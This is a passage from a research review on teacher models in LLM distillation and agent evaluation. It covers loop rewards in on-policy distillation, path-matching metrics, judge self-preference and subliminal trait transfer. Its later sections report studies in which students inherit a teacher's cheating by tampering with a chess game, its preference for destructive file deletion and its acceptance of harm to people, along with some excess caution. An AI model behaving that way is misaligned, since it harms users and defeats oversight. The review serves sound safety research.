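|---|---|---|---|---|
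| Teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before OPD | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after OPD | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The training loss settled as smoothly as in a successful run, so it did not reveal the failure. But the cause was visible before training. When the researchers ranked the untrained student's responses by the teacher's average score, the top group contained the most overlong and repetitive text and almost no correct answers. Training then made such responses more common.

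*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen. Once a student is stuck in a loop, both it and the teacher give a high probability to more repetition. Most other tokens score below zero, because the student tends to give its own choices more probability than the teacher does. Suppose the first 1,000 tokens of a response average −0.3. The student then repeats itself for 7,000 tokens, giving each one a probability of 0.95 while the teacher gives it 0.97. Each repeated token scores ln(0.97/0.95), or about 0.02, which raises the average for the whole response to −0.02 even though the repetition brings it no closer to an answer.

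The simplest remedy is to exclude responses that reach the length limit from the loss. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, this raised the student's average on four competitions from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about 10% of responses remained. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the gain was only 0.5 points. Fine-tuning the student before OPD worked better, with an average of 16.4%, because that student rarely wrote the repetitive text, though it also started out stronger.

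Fu and colleagues instead compare the two models over the teacher's most probable next tokens, so the update no longer depends on the one token the student wrote. When training alternated between maths and the household tasks in ALFWorld, this raised the maths average from 34.8 to 41.7 and ALFWorld success from 90.6% to 95.3%. Li, Zuo and colleagues had found little benefit from comparing more tokens, so the advantage may depend on which teacher and student are paired.

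A teacher sometimes gives a student's text a low score only because the two models split it into different tokens. This can happen with the marker that opens a model's reasoning. When Fu and colleagues trained on maths alone, masking such markers raised the average score from 36.4 to 40.7, most of the way to the 41.7 that their new objective reached. However, five problems from AIME 2024 account for most of that gain.

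Dropping every problem that the teacher gets wrong may avoid bad scores, but it evidently also discards useful scores on parts of problems that the teacher can't finish. In *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-8B as the teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, and varied how much the teacher's scores counted on the problems it had failed. The student averaged 55.0% on three maths competitions when those scores counted fully, 55.5% when they didn't count at all, and 56.4% when they counted at a reduced weight.

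Ai and colleagues reached 57.1% by giving each of the student's attempts its own weight. They trained a copy of the student only on problems that the teacher had solved, and then measured how this changed the probability of every token in the other attempts:

ℓₜ = log π_copy(yₜ | hₜ) − log π_student(yₜ | hₜ)

If a token's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3, ℓ is about 0.41. Attempts with high, steady values of ℓ got a weight of 0.35, and those with low or erratic values got 0.15. This extra stage doubled the compute needed for training but scored only 0.7 points higher than giving every failed problem the same reduced weight, so most of the benefit comes from reducing the weight on problems the teacher failed.

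### How often does the teacher's advice help?

In *Look Ahead Before You Distill*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a teacher's advice on 1,000 failed runs by student agents. In each run, they found the turn where teacher and student disagreed most, replaced the student's response with the teacher's, and let the student finish. The outcome improved in 30.9% of runs, compared with 5.7% when they replaced a response at a random turn.

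| Benchmark | Runs | Improved | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks | 500 | 31.8% | 68.2% | – |
| WebShop, online shopping | 250 | 36.8% | 47.6% | 15.6% |
| ScienceWorld, science experiments | 250 | 23.2% | 54.4% | 22.4% |

A failed ALFWorld run can't get worse, because the benchmark records only success or failure. On the other two benchmarks, which give partial credit, the advice helped in 30% of runs, changed nothing in 51% and hurt in 19%. On ScienceWorld it hurt almost as often as it helped. The student's later actions are random, so some of the gains and losses are luck. Even so, a large disagreement is poor evidence that the teacher's correction is right, though it does show where a correction might matter.

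Their method, FutureBridge, therefore tests each correction before training on it. It keeps the teacher's response only if the teacher prefers a larger share of the student's tokens in the next three turns than it did in the original run. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, this raised average success by 16.6 points over ordinary OPD. About half of that gain came from a training schedule taken from an earlier method.

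The test relies on the teacher's token preferences, but *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (Zhao and Yu, 2026) argues that these preferences are themselves faulty. When Zhao and Yu ran FutureBridge on other pairs of models, it beat ordinary OPD in only 5 of 12 comparisons, and never by more than 1.4 points.

Zhao and Yu asked whether a teacher gives bad scores late in a run because the student has reached a situation that the teacher can't handle. They took the states, from the fifth turn on, where the teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, disagreed most with a 4-billion-parameter student, and had the teacher take over eight times from each. The teacher finished 44.2% of the time on ALFWorld, 10.2% on WebShop and 27.5% on ScienceWorld, compared with 39.9%, 6.1% and 18.6% for the student. Among the states from which the student had gone on to fail, at least one takeover succeeded in 45% on ALFWorld, 14% on WebShop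 and 52% on ScienceWorld, though the teacher had eight tries to the student's one. The teacher could therefore finish from many of these states, but on WebShop about 90% of its takeovers still failed.

The teacher's scores did little to discourage the student from wasting turns. One more search looks reasonable when the teacher scores it in isolation, without seeing that the run will end before the task is done. When Zhao and Yu added a successful takeover to the teacher's input, the teacher's probability for the student's hedging and searching words fell about two to three times as much as its probability for the rest of the student's thinking.

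The R2S method uses this to repair the teacher before OPD. It selects the shortest successful takeover, records how the teacher scores the student's text with that takeover in its context, and trains a copy of the teacher to give the same scores without it. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter student. The share of runs that hit the turn limit covers only settings seen in training.

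| | ALFWorld: success | Out of turns | WebShop: success | Out of turns | ScienceWorld: success | Out of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher acting alone | 63.1% | 39.8% | 33.5% | 56.7% | 32.0% | 35.7% |
| Student after OPD | 65.8% | 34.3% | 34.6% | 55.9% | 34.6% | 31.9% |
| Student after OPD with repaired teacher | 81.9% | 19.5% | 55.9% | 27.5% | 47.8% | 17.1% |

Zhao and Yu attribute the problem to a gap between what the teacher does and what it scores. The gap is probably only part of the explanation, because the teacher acting alone ran out of turns at least as often as its ordinary student. The teacher also wastes turns, and R2S corrects this by choosing the teacher's shortest successes. Fine-tuning the teacher itself on the selected takeovers produced roughly half to two thirds of the student's gain. R2S also needs many takeovers, up to 19,200 for each combination of teacher,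 student and benchmark.

### What a better checker can fix

A stricter checker reduces false passes. On tasks that the teacher solves 10% of the time, the share of accepted runs that are false would fall from 47% to 8% if the checker accepted 1% of failures instead of 10%. The SWE-Gym audit turned its counterexamples into 493 new tests for 143 tasks, and kept a test only if the developer's fix and every patch not labelled false passed it.

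Writing such tests automatically is hard. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write test suites for 619 software issues and ran the suites on patches from coding agents. The best configuration reproduced the bug on 59.3% of tasks, but it also accepted the correct patches and rejected the wrong ones on only 9.2%. A developer who replaces weak tests with generated ones may therefore accept fewer wrong patches but reject more correct ones.

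Even a perfect checker of final results can't find a bad step in a successful run. Finding one requires judging the step itself, either with a critic or by comparing it with a known fix. In OPD, a length limit can catch endless repetition, and a checker can help select good takeovers. When Zhao and Yu selected takeovers by their true result instead of a model's judgement, WebShop success rose from 55.9% to 65.0%, with little change on the other two benchmarks. But the teacher still had to learn to score the student's text differently. Checking results also can't catch a trait that the student picks up from its teacher if the trait causes no visible error.

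## Can a stronger model's runs serve as the standard for judging weaker agents?

Developers also use strong models to evaluate agents. They may compare an agent's score with the strong model's, check the agent's steps against one of the strong model's runs, or ask the strong model to judge the agent's work. All three methods give misleading results if the developer treats the strong model as an upper-bound oracle, and none of them requires that assumption.

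### How much of the gap has the student closed?

Results tables often show the teacher's score in the top row. To summarise how far training moves a student towards that score, Li, Zuo and colleagues use the gap recovery rate:

G = (student after training − student before training) / (teacher − student before training)

If a student goes from 40 solved tasks to 48 and its teacher solves 60, the student has closed 8 tasks of a 20-task gap, so G is 40%. Dividing the student's score by the teacher's gives 80%, but the student was already at 67% by that measure before training.

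G depends on the teacher's lead as well as on the training. In *Solving Without Stopping*, the 4-billion-parameter student gained about 12 points both with and without thinking mode. That gain closed 73% of the gap without thinking mode but only 37% with it, because the teacher was much further ahead in thinking mode.

When the teacher's lead is small, G becomes unstable. Suppose the untrained student solves 45 tasks, the trained one 49 and the teacher 47. G is then 200%, but it would be 400% if the teacher had solved one task fewer. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the raw scores, and consider the ratio informative only when the teacher's lead is large enough to keep it stable.

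### What the averages hide

Two models with similar scores may solve different tasks. Suppose the teacher solves 60 of 100 tasks and the trained student solves 48, of which 40 are among the teacher's:

| | Teacher solves | Teacher fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student solves | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| Student fails | 20 | 32 | 52 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The student solves 48 tasks, 80% of the teacher's 60, but only 40 of them (67% of the teacher's 60) are tasks that the teacher also solved. The other 8 are tasks the teacher missed, so the two models together solve 68, and the teacher's score is not an upper bound on how many tasks can be solved. The overlap has to be measured task by task, because the same two scores could occur with anywhere from 8 to 48 tasks in common. A developer who replaces the teacher with the student loses 20 tasks that the teacher solved, while one who can run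 both models gains from the 8 new ones.

Some of those 8 may be luck, though. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), one agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It solved 77 tasks every time, 28 never, and the other 45 sometimes. These counts imply that, for two runs through the tasks picked at random, the second would solve on average between about 6 and 12 tasks that the first had missed. Only repeated runs of both models can therefore show whether a student's additions to its teacher's results are more than chance.

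The standard a teacher sets also depends on the number of attempts. The same agent solved 68% of tasks on an average attempt, 81% at least once in eight attempts, and 51% on all eight. Comparing a student's single attempts with a teacher's best of eight would make the student look much weaker than it is.

A stronger model's results also depend on the harness. Kang and colleagues' teacher, for example, solved fewer of the harder maths problems as an agent with tools than when it reasoned in text. Another difficulty is that companies withdraw old model versions. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had to switch from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 2.0 for a late experiment in *Preference Leakage* because the older version was no longer available.

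### Matching the teacher's path

A developer can also treat a teacher's trajectory as the path that other agents should follow. *GeoAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse maps, compares an agent's tool use with a reference in three ways:

- Exact matching measures how far the agent follows the reference from the first step without deviating.
- In-order matching measures the share of reference steps that the agent takes in the right order, ignoring any extra steps in between.
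- Any-order matching ignores order. It combines precision P (the share of the agent's steps that match the reference) and recall R (the share of reference steps that the agent takes) into the score 2PR/(P + R).

Suppose the reference for the library repair is to run the tests, open a file, edit it and run the tests again. If we compare only the kinds of step and count repeated steps separately, three other agents would score as follows:

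| Agent's run | Program works? | Exact | In order | Any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the release notes, then follows the reference | Yes | 0% | 100% | 89% |
| Runs the tests, changes the file with a script, runs the tests | Yes | 25% | 50% | 57% |
| Follows the reference but makes a wrong edit | No | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Comparing the content of the edits would catch the third agent's mistake, but it would also reject more working edits because they differ from the teacher's.

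Some benchmarks require agents to match a reference run closely. *T1-Bench* (2026) passes a conversation only if the agent reproduces every reference tool call, with the same parameters and outputs. In *Act2Intention* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, one measure can count pressing the phone's back button as a mistake if the reference uses the app's own back button. An earlier dataset of phone tasks, *Android in the Wild* (2023), reports that human checkers usually gave agents higher scores than complete action matching did, because many tasks have several valid actions.

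Path matching can also overstate an agent's success. On the mapping tasks in *GISAgentBench* (2026), agents performed 68% to 83% of the required operations but produced a fully correct result on only 12% to 33% of tasks. The two measures were almost perfectly correlated across models (r = 0.99), so path matching was useful for comparing these models but not for estimating how often they succeed.

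Using several reference runs per task allows for more than one valid route. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) merged successful runs on the same programming task into a branching diagram. Runs that begin alike share a path until they diverge, so each complete path is an approach that worked. They scored new runs on how well they matched the diagram and on whether they explored, edited and tested in a sensible order. By this measure, 10.7% of 1,136 passing runs were "lucky passes", which reached a working patch through blind retries, for example, or without proper testing. Ranking eight models by this score instead of by pass rate moved some by up to five places.

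The 10.7% figure depends on a cut-off that Sahoo and colleagues adapted from the one that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot study. Their method also needs at least five passing runs per task, which ruled out 13 of their 60 tasks. An agent that finds a new route can also get a low score. *AuditKIT* (2026), an evaluation toolkit that accepts several reference routes and uses the closest one, therefore describes its path scores as measuring compatibility with the reference, not success.

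### Checking the result or the evidence

Checking the final state avoids most of these problems. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains that an agent passes a task in τ-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, if it leaves the system in the same state as the reference actions would, even if it takes different steps.

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*) had experts review 496 runs from four tool-use benchmarks. The experts disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts (18.5%). The causes included requiring agents to follow the reference path, errors in the answer keys, and judge models that gave credit for unfinished work. The researchers' own evaluator checks the final state and uses a judge model only for matters such as communication quality. It agreed with experts 95.5% of the time, but on a different benchmark, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

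State checks can also be too narrow. For *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two people reviewed the verdicts of OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Neither found any false passes, but one identified 37 successful runs that the checking scripts had rejected, and the other identified 35. In one case, the agent named a photo "Mount Huashan.jpg", which wasn't among the accepted names. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) tested a model that picks the best of several runs on OSWorld tasks. According to the scripts, it chose correctly 78.4% of the time, but human review of the apparent mistakes raised this to 92.8%.

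The final state also can't show whether an agent looked something up or guessed, because reading a record doesn't change it. *EnvFactory* (2026), a system for training tool-using agents, therefore combines both kinds of check:

R = α · R_path + (1 − α) · R_state − γ · P_length

R_path measures how well the tool calls match the reference, R_state compares the final states, and P_length penalises long runs. The weights α and γ set how much the path and the length count. The score is a compromise, because an agent that succeeds by a different path can still lose up to α.

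GroundEval, a framework that Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, introduces, checks whether the agent consulted the evidence its answer depends on. For each task, a reviewed specification lists what the agent must check, which sources it may use and how recent they may be, but doesn't prescribe an order. The score is:

S = (w_a · answer + w_t · evidence) · (1 − v)²

Here w_a and w_t are weights that add up to 1, and v is the rate at which the agent broke the rules on access and dates. If v is 25%, the agent loses 44% of its score.

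In one test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to find out whether someone at a simulated company had created a certain page. It answered no without opening the page, which did exist. It scored 0.000 for its answer and 0.273 for its evidence, which gave 0.191 overall because evidence has a weight of 0.7 on such questions. Two judge models, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, rated the same answer 0.90 and 0.85.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the judges than it looks, because they saw only the question and the answer and so couldn't discover the mistake. An ordinary answer key would have caught it. Evidence scoring is more useful when an agent correctly answers "no" without looking, because the same habit will produce a wrong answer on another task. Basing the specification on a teacher is also risky. GroundEval drafts it from an observed run, so if the teacher skipped a necessary check, a human reviewer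 has to notice that it is missing.

Judges can do better when they see the agent's steps. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that considered only the outcome flagged 34% of runs in which the agent had used the wrong tool and 33% of faultless runs, so it detected this error no better than chance. A 14-billion-parameter judge that examined each step caught every wrong-tool error and raised no false alarms, but an 8-billion-parameter judge given the same task flagged every faultless run.

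### Judges that favour their own students

Many tasks have no automatic check, so developers use a strong model to compare agents' answers. If that model also wrote the training data for one of the agents, it may rate that agent's answers higher because their style resembles its own. Li, Sun and colleagues call this preference leakage.

To measure it, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged pairs of students on two sets of mostly open-ended questions. Let W(i, j) be the win rate of teacher i's student when teacher j is the judge. The leakage score for two teachers i and j is:

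PLS = ½ [ (W(i, i) − Aᵢ)/Aᵢ + (W(j, j) − Aⱼ)/Aⱼ ]

Here Aᵢ is the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j), and Aⱼ is the average of W(j, j) and W(j, i). If each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the score is 20%. Bias in either judge can produce this difference.

The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with the Mistral students and 27.9% with the Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini it was 16.4% and 21.9%, but for GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero. With the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, Li, Sun and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

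| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges couldn't recognise their own students' answers better than chance, but a small classifier correctly identified a student's teacher 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths problems.

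A judge may also prefer a related model's answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated this from favoritism by comparing how different judges rated the same model family. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges. Across four families, the average advantage was 6.7 percentage points. Answer order was a bigger problem, as swapping it changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons.

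Objective criteria don't eliminate self-preference bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether programs would pass particular tests. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own programs as in those of unrelated models, though it judged 97% of all tests correctly. On another benchmark, a majority vote among judges from five families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. In November 2026, *PRIMEAPE*, a multilingual benchmark for judge models, found that most judges it tested still favoured related models more than human raters and unrelated judges did.

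These later studies tested related models, not students trained on a judge's data. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, a small study from October 2026, did test such students and found no consistent leakage. Two 8-billion-parameter students learned to coach dental hygienists from 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 examples written by Claude. If this training made Claude favour them, the scores Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave them should have risen relative to those from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as the training set grew. None of the seven criteria showed this rise for both students. But 1,000 examples may be enough to teach Claude's style, in which case the study would miss the bias. Li, Sun and colleagues' comparison of students with different teachers is a more direct test, though their judges are now old.

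### What a teacher reference should report

A developer who uses a teacher as a standard should give readers enough detail to see whether another reasonable comparison would change the result:

- The report should name the exact model version and harness, and state the tools, limits and number of attempts, which should be the same for teacher and student. If the two need different budgets, Luo and colleagues recommend comparing them at several.
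- It should give raw scores for the teacher and for the student before and after training, with the uncertainty from repeated runs. It should also count the tasks that only the teacher or only the student solved, and say how the developer checked for false successes.
- If the developer matches paths, readers need to know where the reference runs came from, how many routes they cover, and how often the matching rejects a run that reached a correct result.
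- If a model acts as judge, the report should disclose its relation to the teacher and student, and measure its agreement with people on a sample. An unrelated judge should assess the same answers, with both judges seeing them in both orders.

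## Do a teacher's habits and values pass to the student?

A student can match its teacher's success rate and still pick up a habit its developer didn't want, such as deleting files too readily. Removing visible errors and flawed steps from the training data doesn't rule this out. In several experiments, students took on a teacher's preferences from data that showed no obvious sign of them.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

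Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect, which they call subliminal learning, in a 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in 2026. The design, which van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría reproduced in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), works like this:

1. The researchers give a model a trait, such as a love of owls, by fine-tuning it or by adding a standing instruction to its input.
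2. This teacher writes material that has nothing to do with the trait, such as number sequences, code or step-by-step reasoning.
3. A filter removes any reference to the trait.
4. A copy of the original model trains on what is left. A control copy trains on data from a teacher without the trait.
5. The researchers ask both students neutral questions, for example what their favourite animal is.

According to Particle News' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, students of a teacher model with a preference for owls mentioned owls more than 60% of the time, compared with a baseline of about 12%. Students also produced harmful output after training on a misaligned teacher's number sequences, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, according to a Japanese-language summary from Nature Asia. Transfer occurred mainly when teacher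 and student were the same model.

### Why a shared starting point matters

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises a theoretical argument by Cloud and colleagues. They argue that if teacher and student start from the same parameters, then under suitable conditions, imitating the teacher on any data moves the student towards the teacher.

A simplified version takes a few lines. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait in one small training step, d_T. On an unrelated input, that step changes the teacher's output by about J d_T, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each parameter. A student with the same starting parameters, training to match this output with squared error and learning rate η, takes the step:

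d_S = η Jᵀ J d_T

The overlap between the two steps is therefore:

d_S · d_T = η ‖J d_T‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the input. If the teacher's step was a gradient step on a loss that falls as the model's love of owls grows, a small enough student step will also lower that loss or leave it about the same.

A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows why the starting point matters. The model's preference for owls is b, its score for the number 7 is a + b, and both parameters start at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises b to 0.1, which also raises its score for 7 to 0.1. Training a student only to match this score raises a and b to 0.05 each, so the student acquires half of the teacher's preference. If the student were a separately trained model, its score for 7 might instead be a − b. Matching the teacher would then lower b to −0.05, reducing the student's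 preference for owls.

The argument covers one small step, whereas fine-tuning takes many. It makes transfer between copies of a model plausible but doesn't predict how strong the transfer will be.

### Which traits pass, and between which models

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect in open models, but its strength varied greatly. With Qwen2.5-7B, a student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control student. However, some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal. Transfer was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. It was also weaker through chess moves than through numbers.

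Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for some of this variation. A trait-inducing instruction shifts a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, in a fairly constant direction:

v = E[ h(with the trait instruction) − h(with a neutral instruction) ]

Here h stands for the activations for a prompt, and the average is over many prompts. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. When Blank and colleagues removed v from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing passed to the student. Reversing the student's shift after training removed more than half of the acquired preference.

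They then added v directly to an untrained model. For four of the 16 animals, adding v never made the model name the animal, and none of those four preferences passed to students. Their account also explains why transfer is harder between different models, because each model represents a concept in its own way.

Tang, Anand and Paulo trained many thousands of small students and found transfer between models with different starting parameters, training data, sizes and architectures, though it was much weaker than between copies. For Pythia models with 160 million parameters, 97% of students trained by a copy of themselves showed a stronger preference than any control student, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When teacher and student differed in both starting parameters and data order, 19% of students did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

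The advantage of copies was less consistent in on-policy distillation (OPD). A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. OPD gives the student the teacher's probabilities for words that never appear in the text, including names of animals, so filtering the text can't remove all of those probabilities. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can pass through a judge's scores to a student that learns only from its own outputs and those scores.

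Favourite animals and trees are simple traits, as Nature Asia notes, so *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested cheating, which is closer to what worries developers of agents. The teacher, a version of Qwen3.6-27B, cheated in a chess environment where an agent can win only by tampering with the game. Three students trained on the teacher's probabilities for number sequences attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games on average, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students.

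### The agent that learned to delete

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether a teacher's preference for destructive actions can pass to a student through the teacher's work on safe tasks. To create the teacher, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks for which deletion was the right response, such as handling a file that contains attack code. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and generating reports.

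Dang and colleagues discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 word patterns, including "delete", "remove", "clean" and "flush". They ran the whole procedure with three random seeds, which left 64, 245 and 127 plans. In a typical remaining plan, the agent uses a reporting tool to record the results of a load test. They then trained fresh copies of Llama-3.1-8B on these plans.

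The test had 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account with unusual login activity. The agent could delete something, but it could also archive a file, suspend an account or ask for a review. Over 1,500 trials, the students chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model.

Two control groups show how much of this difference came from the teacher's preference. One learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other had a format-matched teacher, trained on the same 150 tasks with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. Dang and colleagues also built a multi-turn environment in which tools really ran and the agent could look things up before acting:

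| Student | Destructive action first, single turn | Destructive action first, multi-turn | Multi-turn runs ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Teacher trained on random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Format-matched teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Teacher trained to delete | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

In the single-turn test, students became more destructive even when their teacher had no preference for deletion. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the short format of the plans, which taught students to commit to an action immediately. When agents could investigate first, both control groups chose destructive actions about as rarely as the untrained model did. Students of the deletion teacher still chose them 20 points more often than the format-matched group, and this gap is the best estimate of the effect of the teacher's preference.

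The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the three students scored 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% in the single-turn test. The average rose in all five teacher-student pairs of smaller models that Dang and colleagues tried, and also with Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. But when a Llama teacher taught a Qwen student, the average rose only from 16.2% to 25.5%, and one of the three students fell to 3.6%.

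The command-line tasks in TerminalBench gave much weaker evidence. The teacher tended to run `chmod 777`, which gives every user full access to a file, and the researchers replaced each such command in the teacher's data with a more restrictive one. The student's first permission command was fully permissive in 2 of the 26 tasks where it issued one (7.7%), while the untrained model never did this. Dang and colleagues ran the test once and say they can't distinguish the result from noise.

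It is unclear what in the plans passed on the preference for deletion. The surviving plans mostly used milder actions than the format-matched teacher's, so copying the visible actions should have made the students more cautious. The filter may have contributed. It removed up to 84% of the deletion teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', so the student could have learned something from which tasks survived that it couldn't learn from any single plan. That can't be the whole explanation, because the larger Qwen models showed the effect even though the filter kept most of their data.

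The students' behaviour changed mainly when instructions left open whether to delete. When the prompt forbade deletion, they nearly always complied, and their scores on knowledge and maths tests stayed close to the original model's.

### Values in correct science answers

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used correct answers to science questions as training data, which is more realistic than number sequences. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B by training it on 22 scenarios that ended in a choice. One version learned to accept a risk of harm to people, and the other learned to avoid it.

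They measured the result with ManagerBench, in which an agent must choose between advancing its objective and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The original model avoided harm in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-accepting version in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding version in 56.3%. General knowledge scores and willingness to answer harmful requests barely changed, so standard tests of either wouldn't have distinguished the two versions.

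Both teachers and the original model then answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions for which every version had a correct answer, and none of the questions involved harmful requests. They trained three students on the answers: Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. The students generally got better at the questions, and all three moved towards their teacher's disposition. The two teachers' Qwen2.5-7B students differed by 27.7 points in harm avoidance, nearly as much as the teachers themselves, which differed by 31.4 points. For Granite, the gap between students was 23.5 points.

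To find out what carried the disposition, Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens, the places where one teacher's most probable next token differs from the other's. These made up only about 2% of the text and were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". The researchers then trained new students without those tokens in the loss, and others without the same number of randomly chosen tokens. They also tried OPD. The table shows how often students avoided harm, in per cent:

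| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, harm-avoiding teacher | Qwen2.5-7B, harm-accepting teacher | Granite, harm-avoiding teacher | Granite, harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers | 58.7 | 31.0 | 51.5 | 28.1 |
| Random tokens left out | 58.1 | 31.0 | 53.6 | 27.5 |
| Divergence tokens left out | 51.3 | 31.7 | 46.3 | 36.8 |
| OPD | 35.8 | 28.4 | 42.5 | 33.4 |

Leaving out the divergence tokens removed 59% of the gap for Granite but only 29% for Qwen2.5-7B, with no significant loss of accuracy on the science questions. A developer would struggle to use this as a defence, because finding the tokens requires a second version of the teacher with the opposite disposition. OPD produced smaller gaps, but it used different questions, so it isn't necessarily safer.

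Having another model paraphrase the answers didn't reliably stop the teacher's tendencies from passing to the student. In all nine combinations of paraphraser and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's student still avoided harm more often. The paraphraser also influenced the students. After Ministral rewrote the answers, every Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm less often than it had before training, including the one with the harm-avoiding teacher.

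Later safety training gave mixed results. Tang and Yen used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. For Granite, this raised harm avoidance from 28.1% to 65.5% in the student of the harm-accepting teacher and from 44.7% to 72.5% in the student of the original teacher, so the gap between the two students shrank from 16.6 points to 7.0. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap shrank only from 14.6 points to 12.8. Ordinary fine-tuning on safety data lowered harm avoidance to below 8% of scenarios in all four students.

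Imprinting was weaker when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with versions of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as teachers. The gap was smaller for Ministral students, and Granite students hardly differed. With either family of teachers, the teacher's disposition had no consistent effect on whether students answered harmful requests. In a separate test of tool use under pressure, when a misaligned tool had an openly harmful name, students of the harm-accepting Qwen teacher chose it more often, but the pattern was less clear when the name sounded harmless.

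Good dispositions can pass in the same way. The students of the harm-avoiding Qwen teacher avoided harm more often than before training. They also became more reluctant in control scenarios where only property was at risk, so some of the gain was general caution. Dang and colleagues saw a stronger version of this excess caution. A student of their format-matched teacher, which preferred reversible actions, chose a reversible action in 82.7% of the tasks that required deletion. The student probably learned this by ordinary imitation, since the filter hadn't removed reversible actions from that teacher's plans.

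### Habits that nobody planted

Researchers gave nearly all of these teachers their trait on purpose, often in an extreme form. The deletion teacher, for instance, was trained only on tasks that called for deletion. A commercial model's unwanted habits are probably weaker, and real training sets are larger and more varied. Dubiński and colleagues say their results don't establish how much such transfer matters in practice.

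Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared a teacher and student that nobody had modified for such an experiment. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a programming agent, had trained on runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Oderinwale turned each agent's runs into a distribution over kinds of action and measured the distance between two agents, p and q, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

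H is entropy in bits, so the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If one agent splits its actions evenly between editing and testing, and another edits 90% of the time and tests 10%, the divergence is about 0.15.

The divergence between Claude and its student was 0.25, compared with an average of 0.52 between generations of the same model family and 0.53 for one model in two different harnesses. Teacher and student also shared an unusual tendency to create a file and then immediately run a test. But this is a single pair, both agents used the same harness, and Oderinwale doesn't compare the student with its base model before distillation. The shared habits may also matter little for success, since the student's passing runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's tool patterns and its failing runs shared 19.3%.

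### Checking the teacher as well as the data

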